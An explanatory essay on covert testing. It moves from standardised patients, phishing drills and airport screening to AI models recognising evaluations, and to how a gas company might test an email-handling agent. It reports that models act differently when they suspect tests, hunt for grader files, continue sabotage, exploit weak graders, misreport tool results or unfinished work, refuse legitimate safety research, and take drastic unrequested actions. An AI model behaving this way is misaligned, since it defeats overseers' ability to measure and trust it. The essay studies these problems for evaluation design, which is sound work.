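A test is no longer covert once the doctor realises that the patient is an actor, so researchers contact doctors after the visits to ask which patients, if any, they suspected. *Using unannounced standardised patients to obtain data on quality of care* (Wiseman, Lagarde and colleagues, 2019) reports that in most studies in poorer countries, doctors correctly identify 5% of the actors or fewer. *Are there valid proxy measures of clinical behaviour?*, a systematic review, found three reports that gave a detection rate, which was about 3%.

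The rate of detection depends on how researchers define and measure it. *Comparing the Quality of Direct-to-Consumer Telemedicine*, a Chinese study of online consultations, reported a rate of zero because no doctor voiced a suspicion. This measure is weak because a doctor may suspect an actor and politely carry on. Carol Franz and colleagues sent actors on about 300 visits to American doctors and got rates between 5% and 24%, depending on how strictly they defined detection.

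Actors find it much harder to pass as existing patients. In *Fielding incognito standardised patients as 'known' patients in a controlled trial*, researchers put invented medical histories into the files of 50 general practices. Trainee doctors recognised the actor in 74 of 287 visits (26%), mainly because of flaws in the records or the acting.

The gas company's forged email has the same weakness. To be believable, the fictional resident needs a customer account, a meter and perhaps earlier correspondence, all of which the agent can check in seconds. The empty building in the company's plan would fail that check unless the testers also changed the records, and they would then have to undo those changes after the test.

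A rough calculation shows how much detection could distort a result. If doctors who recognise an actor improve by about 16 points, as those under open observation did, a detection rate of 5% raises the average score by 0.8 points, and a rate of 26% raises it by about 4. The first error is negligible for most purposes, but the second is as large as many of the differences testers look for. Before revealing the test, the gas company should ask the engineer whether anything about the report seemed odd, because people who learn they were tested tend to remember having suspected it.

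### What phishing tests teach

Phishing tests, like the one that spread from the US Army, are probably the most common covert tests of office staff. The employer usually shows a training page to anyone who clicks the link or enters a password. Several large randomised trials have measured whether the page helps.

*Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice* (Ho, Mirian and colleagues) analysed eight months of tests at UC San Diego Health, a large Californian hospital system. Staff in the training groups clicked slightly less often than a control group that saw only an error message. *Phishing in Organizations* (Lain, Kostiainen and Čapkun, 2021) found the opposite in a 15-month study at another large employer, where staff who saw the training page went on to click more. *Content, Nudges and Incentives* (Lain, Jost and colleagues, 2024) reports a shorter trial designed to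 separate the effect of the page's content from that of a reminder.

| Trial | Staff | Fake emails each | Effect of the training page |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues | 19,789 | 8 | 1.7 percentage points fewer clicks |
| Lain and colleagues, 2021 | 14,733 | 8 | About 0.9 points more clicks |
| Lain and colleagues, 2024 | 4,554 | 3 | Fewer repeated mistakes, but no better than a warning email |

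The 0.9-point figure is the 506 extra clicks in the training groups divided by the roughly 59,000 emails those groups received. One explanation is that the page gave employees a false sense of security. Of those who answered a later questionnaire and remembered the page, 43% said seeing it had made them feel safe.

In San Diego, people closed the training page immediately in 37% to 51% of cases, depending on the type of page, and completed the training in only 24%. Those who finished an interactive version were less likely to click later than those who did not, but people who finish training may already be more careful.

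The 2024 trial helps explain why a page that people hardly read could still do some good. Some employees who entered their details on a fake site saw the page. Others got only an email warning that another mistake would mean compulsory training, with their manager copied in. A control group heard nothing. Among people who fell for at least one email, 7.9% of the control group fell for all three, compared with 0.7% of those who saw the page and 1.5% of those who got the warning. These percentages are imprecise because they represent only about ten, one and two people. But the warning worked about as well as the page without teaching anything about phishing, so the benefit probably came from the reminder. A five-minute call to the engineer on the morning of the test may therefore achieve as much as a course.

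These trials measured what the training page adds to a test. They cannot show whether testing itself makes staff more careful, because the control groups received the fake emails too. To learn that, an employer would have to leave some staff untested for a year and then compare how the tested and untested staff handle real attacks.

The San Diego results also show that the failure rate depends heavily on the message. A fake notice about vacation policy fooled 30.8% of recipients, while a fake request about an Outlook password fooled 1.8%. An employer that used the first email in January and the second in June could report a large improvement even if its staff had learned nothing. If the gas company wants to know whether its agent or its engineers have improved, it has to use messages of similar difficulty or assign them at random, as the hospital system did.

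### How staff feel about it

CREST's *Phishing your staff*, guidance from a British centre for security research, warns that people who fear punishment are unlikely to report attacks quickly, if at all. Critics of phishing tests argue that the tests themselves turn staff against the security team, but surveys only partly support that claim.

Schöps, Gutfleisch and colleagues (2024), in *Simulated Stress*, questioned employees of a manufacturing company immediately after an unannounced phishing test. People who had clicked the link rated their stress at 5.40 out of 10, while people who had reported the email rated theirs at 3.39. The clickers' higher score may not show harm from failing, because they rated an average working day almost the same, at 5.50. When asked to compare their stress with how they had felt before the email, clickers described a small rise and reporters a similarly small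 fall, so success may have relaxed the reporters about as much as failure upset the clickers.

Employees who clicked were also less confident that they could recognise phishing, at 3.56 out of 5 compared with 4.10 for those who didn't. The researchers had no measurements from before the test, so less confident people may have been more likely to click in the first place. Of the employees who gave usable answers to the open questions, 84% called the test effective. Two mentioned mistrust, and one wrote that they now felt "worthless within the company".

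The survey's main weakness is that its respondents were probably not representative. Only 408 of the 7,554 people who had clicked on or reported the emails completed it (5.4%), and employees who resented being tricked were unlikely to fill in a questionnaire from the people who had tricked them. The 25 volunteers whom Lain and colleagues interviewed for the 2024 trial were mostly positive too, but their company had run such tests for years. Some of them mistakenly thought that the emails were real attacks and that the training page meant the IT department had stopped them.

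Doctors' reactions vary more. In *Impact of Unannounced Standardized Patient Audit and Feedback*, Schwartz, Peskin and colleagues (2020) report that 59 of 64 care providers volunteered for a programme that sent them actors posing as patients. American Medical Association delegates had rejected a similar practice twelve years earlier. The providers in the programme could refuse, which probably explains much of the difference. But *Simulation-based education* notes that clinicians may feel betrayed when they learn that a patient was an actor, even if they consented months before.

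Opinions about a test are also only an indirect measure of trust. A gas company cares more about whether its engineers still act on warnings, and the closest evidence here is whether employees kept reporting suspicious emails. In the 2021 study, they did so at a steady rate for 15 months. About 10% of the reports of fake emails arrived within five minutes, and 30% to 40% within half an hour. People praised for a correct report went on to report more. The study had no comparison group without tests, so reporting might have been higher without them, but the collapse that critics predict did not appear.

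One email in that study did confuse people inside the organisation, and the company cancelled it. The email imitated a scam in which the sender poses as the chief executive. Staff find a forged order from the head of their company hard to check and awkward to question, which is another reason for the gas company to leave its director's name out of a test.

### Weapons that exist only on the screen

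Airport screeners take covert tests during ordinary shifts with very little disruption. In a method called threat image projection, software adds a picture of a weapon to the X-ray image of a real passenger's bag. If the screener presses the threat button, the screener is immediately told that the weapon was artificial, the software removes it, and the screener examines the bag again. If the screener passes the bag, the screener is told about the miss. If the screener flags a bag with no added weapon, staff search it as usual.

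The method avoids most of the causes of the accidents in Hawaii and Slovakia. It uses no physical object that someone could forget in a suitcase. The screener learns at the screen, within seconds, that the alarm was false, usually before anyone else hears of it. However, the method tests only one step, so it cannot show whether a colleague would search the bag properly or whether the police would come.

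Real weapons are so rare that screeners may stop expecting them, and people are more likely to miss what they don't expect. In a laboratory experiment by Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues, volunteers missed 7% of targets when half the images contained one, but 30% when only one image in a hundred did. Projection makes threats seem more common than they are, so it should reduce these misses.

Wolfe and colleagues later tested 125 newly trained American airport screeners on simulated bags. The screeners missed more threats when threats were rare. They did better in a block of rare threats if it followed one in which half the bags contained a threat and they got feedback on each bag. They had become more willing to call something a threat, which catches more weapons but also tends to cause more unnecessary searches. The experiment supports the idea behind projection more than the way it is used, because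 the experiment concentrated the threats in one block, while projection spreads them over a shift. Screeners may also learn to recognise the artificial images, in which case their scores overstate how well they would find a real weapon.

### Whether false alarms slow people down

The worry that tests will slow the engineer's response to real leaks needs separate evidence, because a forged leak report calls for urgent action.

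Laboratory experiments suggest that people adjust quickly to false alarms. James Bliss and colleagues gave volunteers a task to do while alarms of varying reliability went off. About nine in ten volunteers roughly matched their response rate to the share of alarms that were true, so when half the alarms were false, they ignored about half. However, the volunteers had little at stake and no other signs of danger.

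Christopher Bonafide and colleagues filmed nurses at work in an American children's hospital. Of the alarms from patients' monitors, 99% on the ordinary ward and 87% in intensive care required no action. The more such alarms a nurse had heard in the previous two hours, the longer the nurse took to respond to the next one. Workload could explain part of this, since a busy shift brings more alarms and also slows nurses down.

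Studies conflict on whether false tornado warnings make later warnings less effective. Kevin Simmons and Daniel Sutter compared American tornadoes and found more deaths and injuries where a larger share of recent warnings had been false. Expected deaths were 12% to 29% higher when that share was one standard deviation higher. But JungKyu Rhys Lim and colleagues surveyed more than 4,000 residents of the south-eastern United States and found that the local rate of false warnings did not predict whether people said they took shelter. Deaths are a more objective measure than survey answers, though places with many false warnings may also differ in housing or in how storms develop.

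Together, these results make it plausible that tests slow responses somewhat, by an amount that depends on how common false alarms are. A few tests a year would hardly matter to an engineer who already receives many pages. If an engineer gets 50 leak pages a year and 40 are real, two tests lower the share of real ones from 80% to 77%. If the agent pages an engineer only four times a year and every leak is real, two tests lower the share from 100% to 67%. Each test can therefore do more damage when emergencies are rare, and rare emergencies are the ones a company most needs to test.

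What engineers are told after they respond probably matters too. Driving across town and finding nothing is a false alarm, but an engineer who hears within minutes that the report was a test, and that answering it so quickly was right, has an experience closer to a screener's successful find. None of the alarm studies compared these two experiences, but the effect of praise on reporting suggests that a prompt explanation would help.

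### What this means for staff who supervise agents

People who supervise an agent mostly see it do the right thing, which makes them worse at noticing when it doesn't. In a 1993 experiment by Raja Parasuraman and colleagues, volunteers steered a simulated aircraft and managed its fuel while an automatic system monitored the engines. The volunteers caught about a third of the system's failures when its reliability stayed constant and about 82% when it varied. They were not professional pilots and the sessions were short, but a supervisor whose agent has been right for months is in much the same position.

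An operator could adapt threat image projection for this. Where an agent needs approval before it acts, the operator's software could occasionally add a false request to the queue, such as a request to close a leak report without reading it. As soon as the supervisor approved or rejected it, the software would reveal the test and discard the request. The false request should not be connected to any tool, so that approving it would do nothing even if the reveal failed. This would test the supervisor, not the agent, and would work only for actions that need approval.

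A forged request to a supervisor would also be safer than a forged leak report if staff came to expect tests. A supervisor who assumes that every strange request is a test will reject it, which is also the right response to a real one. The same is true of employees who report every odd email and screeners who flag every odd shape. But an engineer who assumes that a strange leak report is a test may go back to sleep even if the leak is real. The reassuring evidence from phishing tests therefore has little bearing on tests that require urgent action, and the gas company should run those much less often.

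A company can check its records for harm by comparing how long engineers take to answer real pages before and after a test. A single company will have too few pages to detect anything but a large change. Several companies could measure the effect of tests directly by pooling their records and choosing at random which sites run tests in a given year.

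## Experiments on whether AI models recognise tests

A machine can sometimes recognise a test from the test itself, without advance notice. Volkswagen's engineers deliberately gave its diesel cars this ability. In an official emissions test, a car stands on rollers and follows a published sequence of speeds while nobody turns the steering wheel. The engine software monitored the steering, speed, running time and air pressure. It ran the pollution controls fully when these matched a test and turned them down on the road.

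In 2013, researchers at West Virginia University put portable measuring equipment into diesel cars and drove them on ordinary roads. A Volkswagen Jetta emitted 15 to 35 times the US limit for nitrogen oxides and a Passat 5 to 20 times, although both had met the limit in the laboratory. The results came out in May 2014. Volkswagen blamed technical problems for more than a year, then admitted in September 2015 to using software that detected emissions tests and reduced emissions during them. About 11 million cars had the software.

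The researchers found the discrepancy by comparing the same car in the test and on the road, without knowing that the software existed. An operator can make the same comparison for an agent's everyday tasks, but not for a serious gas leak that comes up once in several years. If a language model can tell tests from real work, it learned to do so in training, so there is no line of code to find afterwards, and its developer may not know how well it can do this. Researchers therefore try to measure this ability, called evaluation awareness, directly.

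### How researchers measure awareness

The most common method is to search a model's answers and written reasoning for any mention of a test, usually using a second model. This costs little to run and does not interfere with the model's work, but it misses any suspicion the model does not write down. It can also make a passing thought look like a firm belief, since a model may mention that a scene could be a test and then carry on as if it were real.

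Testers can instead ask the model afterwards whether it has just been through an evaluation. This detects more awareness, but the question may prompt a suspicion that the model did not have while it was working. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues, 2026) cites an example from UK AISI. Claude Opus 4.5 spontaneously mentioned being tested in 11.0% of cases and identified evaluations in 12.5% when the institute asked it afterwards. For its successor, Opus 4.6, spontaneous mentions fell to 2.3%, while identification when asked rose to 45.5%. Counting only the spontaneous mentions would have suggested that the newer model was less aware.

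In a sorting test, a model sees one transcript from a test and one from real use, and has to identify which is which. Guessing would be right 50% of the time. In *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds*, Ahlqvist, Guan and colleagues (2026) treat how often a model says it suspects a test as a lower bound on its awareness, and its sorting accuracy as closer to an upper bound. They used Petri, an open-source tool in which one model simulates the users and software that another model interacts with. Four recent models ranked the Petri transcript as more realistic than the real one only 1% to 14% of the time, so they usually spotted the test.

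That result probably overstates how well an agent can recognise a test at work. An agent handles one message at a time and has no real one to compare it with. The real transcripts in that comparison also came from ordinary chatbot conversations, and a model can tell an invented corporate scandal from a request for essay help by the subject alone.

The remaining method is to look for signs of awareness in the model's internal activity. Researchers can use a tool such as a linear probe, a simple formula fitted to that activity to detect one concept. In principle, this could detect suspicions that a model never puts into words. *where we are on evaluation awareness*, a forum post that surveys the field, mentions that Anthropic's Claude Mythos behaved as if it knew it was being tested, while its written reasoning contained no trace of this. It is difficult to check whether a probe works because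 nobody knows for certain which conversations the model took for tests.

Donnelly and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-27B, a model with freely available weights, on about 164,000 invented documents about a family of models that add a section sign (§) to their answers whenever they believe they are being evaluated. The model began adding the sign too, and kept doing so after further training stopped it from discussing evaluations in its reasoning. When the instructions announced an evaluation, the sign's frequency in answers to harmful requests rose from 5% to 94%, so it does seem to depend on the idea of being evaluated. The sign appeared almost every time on multiple-choice exam questions, whereas the original model had remarked that it was looking at a test question in only about a third of cases.

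The researchers then tried ten linear probes and two other kinds of method on this model, without using the meaning of the sign. None could reliably identify which answers would contain the sign, even though the tests had obvious cues that should have made this easier.

In scenes that gave the model an agent's job and a motive to misbehave, the sign appeared in only 0.4% of runs, even when the instructions announced an evaluation. The model did not apply what it had learned about exam questions to this kind of work. This matters for the gas company because the experiment cannot show how well the methods would work on an agent that answers email.

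The 43% that Anthropic published for Claude Mythos 5.2 also depends on internal signals. According to cheema, an investigator with several such tools reviews each transcript, and a judge model then scores the evidence from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means that awareness of a test was connected to a concrete choice. The same procedure gave 36% for Claude Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5. An investigator who combines these tools with reading the transcript may do better than a single probe. Even so, the trend across models seems more trustworthy than any single figure, since a fixed error in the method would affect all four.

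### Clues in the task and clues in the surroundings

UK AISI's April 2026 case study shows why the same model can seem almost unable to recognise tests in one experiment and very good at it in another. In it, Souly and colleagues tested whether models working as research assistants inside an AI company would sabotage safety research. They also examined whether the models recognised that the scenario was fake, and what revealed this.

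The researchers started with records of their own staff's work with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. A model summarised the task in each record, and they ran the same tasks in a simulated version of Claude Code. The real and simulated sets therefore contained the same kinds of work, so a model could tell them apart only by the surroundings, such as the simulated user's manner or the output of a tool. The sabotage scenarios were another set, with the same simulated surroundings but much more unusual tasks.

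On the ordinary tasks, the most accurate model sorted the pairs correctly 62% of the time, and most of the others did worse than chance. On the sabotage scenarios, the models usually recognised the test, and their reasoning often mentioned the sensitive work and high stakes. The researchers had removed most of the clues in the surroundings, but the models could still recognise the test from the task itself.

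A live test in the gas company's real inbox would have the same limit. In the case study, the model that ran the simulation could rewind a conversation and try another approach, and it often did so when the tested model refused or became suspicious. Counting only the final version of each conversation would leave out much of this suspicion. Souly and colleagues also reported averages over all versions. By that measure, an early version of Opus 4.5 mentioned the possibility of a test in 17.1% of cases when it could reason first, and Sonnet 4.5 in 36.3%. GPT-5 never mentioned it, but the institute could not read GPT-5's reasoning, so this is little evidence that GPT-5 did not suspect a test.

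### From a few per cent to 96%

Models have changed so fast that most published rates of test recognition are now out of date. In a November 2025 talk, *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, Hobbhahn (2025) put the rate at 1% to 2% for Claude Sonnet 3.7 and 20.6% for some experimental models. Hobbhahn works at Apollo Research, which tests models for deception. Some of the models he described searched the test machine for files with names like "grader.py" and reasoned about what the grader required.

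A year later, UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reported that a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases. An alignment evaluation tests whether a model behaves as its developers intend, rather than how capable it is. The accompanying technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), concluded that many of the properties that let people oversee AI agents are weakening, some faster than the institute had expected.

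| Claude model | What testers counted | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 3.7 | Awareness, as Hobbhahn reported it | 1% to 2% |
| Sonnet 4.5 | Mentions of a possible test | 36.3% |
| Opus 4.5, early version | Mentions of a possible test | 17.1% |
| Opus 4.6 | Mentions of a possible test | 2.3% |
| Opus 4.6 | Correct answers when asked afterwards | 45.5% |
| Mythos 5.2 | Internal signs linked to a choice | 43% |
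| Mythos 5.2, early version | Considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation | 96% |

These rates cannot be combined into a single curve because they come from different tests and count different things. The two figures for Mythos 5.2 can both be correct, since a model might consider the possibility of a test almost every time but let it affect a choice less than half the time.

The 96% would be more informative alongside a comparable rate for real work. A model that also suspected a test in nearly every real conversation would be generally suspicious rather than good at recognising tests. In Donnelly and colleagues' data, 9.5% of conversations from a public collection of real chats led the original Qwen model to write that somebody might be evaluating it. Some of those users were probably looking for weaknesses in the chatbot, which is similar to testing it, but they were not running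 a formal evaluation.

An operator should assume that an agent built on a recent model may consider whether an unusual message is a test. It is more useful to find out what the agent does next than whether it considered this.

### Whether suspicion changes conduct

The most direct experiments change only how strongly a model suspects it is being tested. For example, researchers can edit the model's written reasoning to delete or insert the thought that this is a test. Hobbhahn reported that covert harmful behaviour became more common when researchers removed this thought and less common when they added it. If that held for all agents, every good test result would somewhat overstate how well the agent behaves outside tests.

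Awareness of being tested does not affect every model's behaviour in the same way. Donnelly and colleagues cite one study in which the size and even the direction of the effect varied between models, and another in which adding or removing stated awareness had at most a small effect on the answers of several open-weight models. They also cite evidence that models trained on descriptions of evaluations may act more safely in tests without mentioning any awareness. Experiments that edit the written reasoning would not detect this effect.

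*SayDo* (Alt, 2026), a benchmark from November 2026, contains evidence for both views. It gave six models everyday instructions that were dangerous because of something in the scene. In one task, a laboratory robot had to prepare a buffer from two bottles, one of bleach and one of hydrochloric acid. Unsafe actions rose from 14% when the models only described in a chat what a robot should do to 47% when they controlled a simulated robot arm. The three open-weight models accounted for the increase.

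Where Alt could read a model's reasoning, that reasoning suggested the model suspected a test in 19% of single-answer episodes and 6% of step-by-step episodes. Each open-weight model acted unsafely less often when it suspected a test. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, which voiced most of the suspicion, acted unsafely 24% of the time when it was suspicious and 39% of the time when it was not.

That difference may have little to do with suspicion. The models were both more suspicious and much safer when they gave single answers, and they were safer then whether or not they suspected a test. Pooling all the episodes would therefore make the suspicious ones look safer even if suspicion had no effect. Alt concludes that awareness did not systematically affect outcomes. In one bleach episode, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash reasoned that it was in "a simulated eval" and that the correct response might be to refuse, but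 then guessed that it was probably expected to pour, and did so.

Suspecting a test can make an agent safer or more reckless, depending on what it thinks the test is for. It will be careful if it thinks the grader wants caution, but it will finish the job if it thinks the grader wants that instead.

Claude Fable 5.2 comes closer to the Volkswagen pattern of behaving better when it detects a test. peralice ran it on a set of tasks with planted temptations to cheat, and it cheated in about 10% of runs, compared with about 30% for Claude Opus 5.5, the next most honest model. As a check, peralice also gave it an ordinary programming task from a public benchmark whose scoring had an accidental flaw, and it exploited the flaw. peralice's impression is that Fable 5.2 misleads users and exploits weak graders about as often as Opus 5.5 does, and differs mainly in how it treats tasks that are recognisable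 as traps. The check used only one task, and peralice has since become less sure of the original interpretation. The design is still good because nobody had planted the temptation in the ordinary task.

Another approach is to make a test more realistic and see whether the model's behaviour changes. Ahlqvist and colleagues had the simulating model write several drafts of each message and keep the one the tested model judged most realistic. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, the test then looked more realistic than the real transcript in 26% of pairs, up from 10%. Concerning behaviour increased in Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, and decreased in GPT-5.5.

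The increase could mean that models had behaved better when they suspected a test, but it could also come from the different plots of the lifelike tests. These were longer and more gradual, and the harmful request was less obvious. Sonnet 4.6 refused when a user announced a harmful plan but went along when the harm was buried in routine work. Opus 4.8 more often claimed to have done things it had not done, and the longer tasks gave it more chances to do so. Either change could occur even if the model never suspected a test.

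GPT-5.5's improvement has a similar explanation. Much of its worst conduct in the cruder tests was drastic action nobody had asked for, such as emailing a regulator. It acted this way when it had found documented wrongdoing, someone had bluntly ordered it to stand down, and no human was available. The realistic versions never combined these conditions, and GPT-5.5 reported its concerns inside the organisation instead. This is mildly encouraging for the gas company, because its agent can always page an engineer.

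The Gram audits of Google's Gemini agents produced similar results. Measured sabotage fell to nearly zero when the scenarios were more realistic and the agents were prodded less. The first results alone would have made the agents seem far more dangerous. The lower figure may be too low, since a less pointed test may not give the agent an opportunity for sabotage. But it is probably the better guide to ordinary work, where nobody is urging the agent towards sabotage.

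A clean test result can make a model look safer than it is. In a later round of tests, UK AISI found no unprompted sabotage of research in any model, but cautioned that evaluation awareness was increasing. When it gave models tasks in which sabotage was already under way, Claude Mythos Preview actively continued the sabotage in 7% of cases, Sonnet 4.6 in 4%, Opus 4.6 in 3% and Opus 4.7 in none. So a model that starts no sabotage in a test may still continue it in other circumstances, and evaluation awareness is only one possible reason for the difference.

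At least one behaviour from the April case study also occurred in real work. In the tests, Sonnet 4.5 and the early Opus 4.5 often refused to help with safety research they objected to. Sonnet 4.5 also refused two real requests from the institute's researchers, one of which was to tidy the formatting of the scenario descriptions. Two cases are too few to show how often such refusals happen in real work.

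The evidence does not support a standard correction, such as doubling every failure rate to allow for models recognising tests. Hsu and Arnesen even found that six OpenAI models did worse in tests than in production. The gas company therefore has to measure the effect on its own agent, and again when the provider replaces the model.

### When tests outnumber real leaks

Better realism cannot remove every reason for suspicion, because an agent can also reason from how often tests occur. Suppose that tests of a scenario arrive at a rate of t a year and real cases at a rate of r, and that nothing in the messages distinguishes them. Out of every t + r such messages, t are tests. An agent that sees one should therefore believe it is a test with probability

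t / (t + r)

If a gas company receives 100 real leak reports a year and sends 100 false ones, each report is as likely to be a test as not. If it sends 900, the probability that a report is a test rises to 90%. However, running fewer tests gives a less precise estimate of the failure rate. The table assumes 100 real reports a year and an agent that fails 5% of its tests.

| Tests a year | Chance that a report is a test | 95% interval for the failure rate |
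|---|---|---|
| 20 | 17% | 0.1% to 25% |
| 100 | 50% | 1.6% to 11.3% |
| 900 | 90% | 3.7% to 6.6% |

If the company runs 100 tests and the agent fails five, the company still can't tell whether the agent mishandles one leak in 60 or one in nine. Running 900 tests gives a fairly good estimate, but then nine out of ten leak reports in the inbox are false.

The problem is worst for rare emergencies. If a certain kind of serious leak happens once every four years and the company runs one test a year, the probability that an apparent leak is a test is 80%. To keep that probability at 10%, the company could run only one test every 36 years.

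Clumsy tests, like frequent ones, raise the probability that a given message is a test. The odds that it is a test are t/r multiplied by how many times more common the message's features are in tests than in real reports. With 100 tests and 100 real reports, the odds start at one to one. If the forged emails contain a feature that is nine times more common in tests, such as a customer account opened last week, the odds rise to nine to one and the probability to 90%, the same as if the testers had sent 900 tests without any such feature.

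The formula gives what a well-informed agent should believe, but the agent may not be well informed. If the company deletes each false report from the agent's memory, the agent cannot count past tests, though it may learn of them from a notice in its instructions or from the staff's email. Its main source is probably its training, where it may have seen many invented emergencies and very few real ones. In that case, t includes every test that the provider and other companies have run, and the gas company controls only a small share of those tests.

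### A real leak that looks like a drill

Test results can be accurate even when any given report is likely to be a test. If the agent cannot tell false reports from real ones, it has to treat both alike, so it fails as often in real leaks as in tests. But frequent testing may raise that failure rate. An agent that would handle every leak carefully if there were no tests may handle all of them carelessly when most reports are tests. The tests would measure this carelessness correctly, but the company might not realise that its testing had caused it.

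A sensible agent should not become careless even when 90% of leak reports are tests. Suppose that ignoring a real leak does 1,000 times as much harm as waking the engineer for nothing. Paging the engineer is then worthwhile unless the chance that the leak is real falls below about one in 1,000. With 100 real reports a year, the company would have to send about 100,000 false ones to push the chance that low. Far fewer tests would be enough to rule out more drastic steps. If shutting off the gas to a block of flats in winter does a tenth as much harm as ignoring a real leak, the agent should stop doing it based on a report alone once there are more than about 1,000 tests a year.

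Agents do not reliably reason like this. Mythos 5 went ahead with an attack in nearly half of Anthropic's replays, even though it had usually written that the target might be real. Järviniemi and colleagues found that the model's arguments for treating people as simulated were often invalid. An agent that can use such arguments to conclude that a stranger's software project is part of an exercise may do the same with a resident's report of a gas smell.

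People also mistake real emergencies for drills. The obstetrician who ran a simulation centre had trouble getting a colleague to come to two real emergencies. But that colleague had only one doubtful phone call to think about, and she eventually came. An operator may run the same model on all its inboxes, and thousands of other companies may use it too, so a habit of treating strange reports as drills would affect all of them at once.

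### What could reduce the problem

The company can make tests harder to recognise by varying its scenarios. If it spreads 900 tests evenly over nine kinds of message, each of which arrives for real 100 times a year, the chance that any such message is a test drops from 90% to 50%. The overall failure rate stays about as precise as before, but the rate for each kind is only as precise as 100 tests allow. This works only if the agent has no easier way to tell tests from real messages. If one employee or one language model writes all 900 tests, they may share a style that links them more clearly than any subject would. Several people should write them, and someone else should check them for shared habits.

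Testing ordinary situations avoids most of the frequency problem. If the inbox gets 50,000 routine messages a year, 900 routine tests make up less than 2% of the total. Such tests can reveal a lot, as peralice's flawed programming task did. The company fears that the agent will claim to have sent a page when it hasn't. It could test for the same fault, for example, by asking the agent to open a routine work order and checking whether the order exists.

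Routine tests can't show how the agent behaves under the particular pressure of an emergency, though, and they don't make emergency tests less conspicuous. The agent judges a message by how many similar messages are tests, so another thousand test questions about boiler appointments would not make it less suspicious of a reported gas leak. In early versions of *SayDo*, models that met a hazard at once often suspected a test, so Alt put one or two harmless tasks before each dangerous one. The gas company could make its emergency tests slightly less conspicuous in the same way, by having its invented resident write about a meter reading some weeks before reporting the leak.

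The most complete solution would be an agent that acts the same way whether or not it believes it is in a test. Anthropic asks this of Claude, and the calculation about paging shows that it is also sensible for an agent that cares about the outcome. Training this behaviour is harder than requesting it, because a developer can reward good conduct only in situations it has set up, and a model may learn to behave well only in situations of that kind. The model may also learn to stop mentioning its suspicions, which would look like progress on the most common measure of test awareness. Opus 4.6 mentioned tests less often than its predecessor but recognised them far more often. Nobody has shown that training caused this, but it does show that a fall in stated suspicion is not enough evidence that a model has become indifferent to tests.

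The gas company cannot train the model, but it can check whether the agent responds to leak reports the same way when told about a test. In a sealed copy of the system, it could send the agent two versions of the same reports, one plain and one with a note saying that the company is testing the inbox this week. Staff might leave such a note in a shared calendar. If the agent fails 5% of the plain reports and 10% of those with the note, the company would need about 435 runs of each version to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. These runs would not wake anyone, and as long as the copy's memory stays separate, they would not add to the number of false reports in the live inbox.

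The company would learn how much one cause of suspicion affects one agent's behaviour. A difference in either direction would be a fault. If the agent becomes more careful after reading the note, its test scores overstate how careful it normally is. If it becomes less careful, it is more likely than usual to mishandle a real leak that arrives during a week of announced tests, and the company should hide its test plans from the agent until the provider has fixed the model.

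## Tests built from deployment data and tests placed in live work

A sealed copy of an agent is safe to test, but its surroundings may differ from the real ones in ways that affect the result. Testers can make the copy more realistic by filling it with recorded work, running the agent's own software, or letting it read live data. They can also place a test in live work. These methods differ in how much of the agent's surroundings are real and how much harm its actions could do.

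### Replaying real conversations

The method with the least risk reuses conversations that have already taken place. OpenAI's researchers call it deployment simulation and explain it in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*. It has five steps:

1. The researchers pick random points in recent conversations with the model in use, and keep everything up to and including the user's message at that point.
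2. An unreleased model writes the next reply.
3. An automated audit searches the new replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has been tracking.
4. A grading model with fixed instructions counts each kind of misbehaviour, and these rates become the forecast.
5. After the release, the researchers grade real conversations in the same way and compare the results with the forecast.

Nobody receives the new replies, so they cannot alarm anyone.

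The study used about 1.3 million conversations from four releases of GPT-5 models between August 2025 and March 2026. The researchers compared the simulation with an older method, which reuses prompts that made earlier models misbehave, on 13 cases where the real rate of a misbehaviour changed by a factor of at least 1.5 between models. The simulation correctly predicted whether the rate would rise or fall in 12 cases (92%), and the older method did so in 7 (54%). The two methods differ by only five cases, three of which concern extremist content, where the older prompts had produced no failures in any model and so gave no prediction.

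For GPT-5.4, the forecasts were on average no more accurate than assuming that the new model would misbehave exactly as often as its predecessor. The simulation helped mainly where behaviour changed a lot, as in a few of the 20 categories. The researchers finalised these forecasts before they looked at the real GPT-5.4 figures, though they had improved the method after the model's release.

| Misbehaviour per 100,000 replies | GPT-5.2, real | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, real |
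|---|---|---|---|
| Misstates or invents tool results | 65 | 198 | 207 |
| Claims to have finished work it has not done | 256 | 281 | 259 |
| Presents facts as true despite contrary reasoning | 268 | 127 | 322 |
| Uses the browser as a calculator while pretending to search | 11 | 1.7 | 35 |

Assuming no change would have missed the threefold rise in false tool results, but the calculator forecast was too low by a factor of 21. The researchers traced most of their largest errors to differences between the simulation's software and the production software. They estimate that the worst error would have been about 2.5-fold without those differences.

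Replay also gives the model few signs of a test. A detector classified at least 98.9% of records from conventional tests as tests, compared with 5.4% of real conversations. On three measures of evaluation awareness, the rate in replays was at most 2.6 times the rate in production. This is expected because the model reads a real user's messages and the earlier model's replies. But most real users ask for ordinary things, so the result does not show that a replayed emergency would look equally natural.

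The gas company could use replay to test each new model its provider offers. It could take last year's 100 real leak reports, cut off each record just before the agent acted, and check whether the new model tries to page the engineer. Running each report 20 times would give 2,000 results without actually paging anyone. These would show how much the model varies from run to run, but they would cover only 100 situations. The company would also have to replace residents' names with believable ones, because blanks might suggest to the model that it is being tested.

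OpenAI's main study left out traffic from companies that build the model into their own software, so the accuracy it reported may not hold for an agent that reads email. Auditors without private records can use public ones, though less accurately. When the researchers replayed WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024, the average error rose from 1.75-fold to 2.44-fold.

### Tools that depend on the outside world

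The simulation stops after one reply, whereas an agent may take hundreds of steps, each depending on the result of the last. Suppose the old agent looked up the address and then opened a work order. If the new one checks the engineers' rota first, the record does not contain the result of that check. Testers could try to rebuild every outside system as it was that day, but this is often impossible. They could also connect the new model to the live systems, but then it might cause the harm they want to predict.

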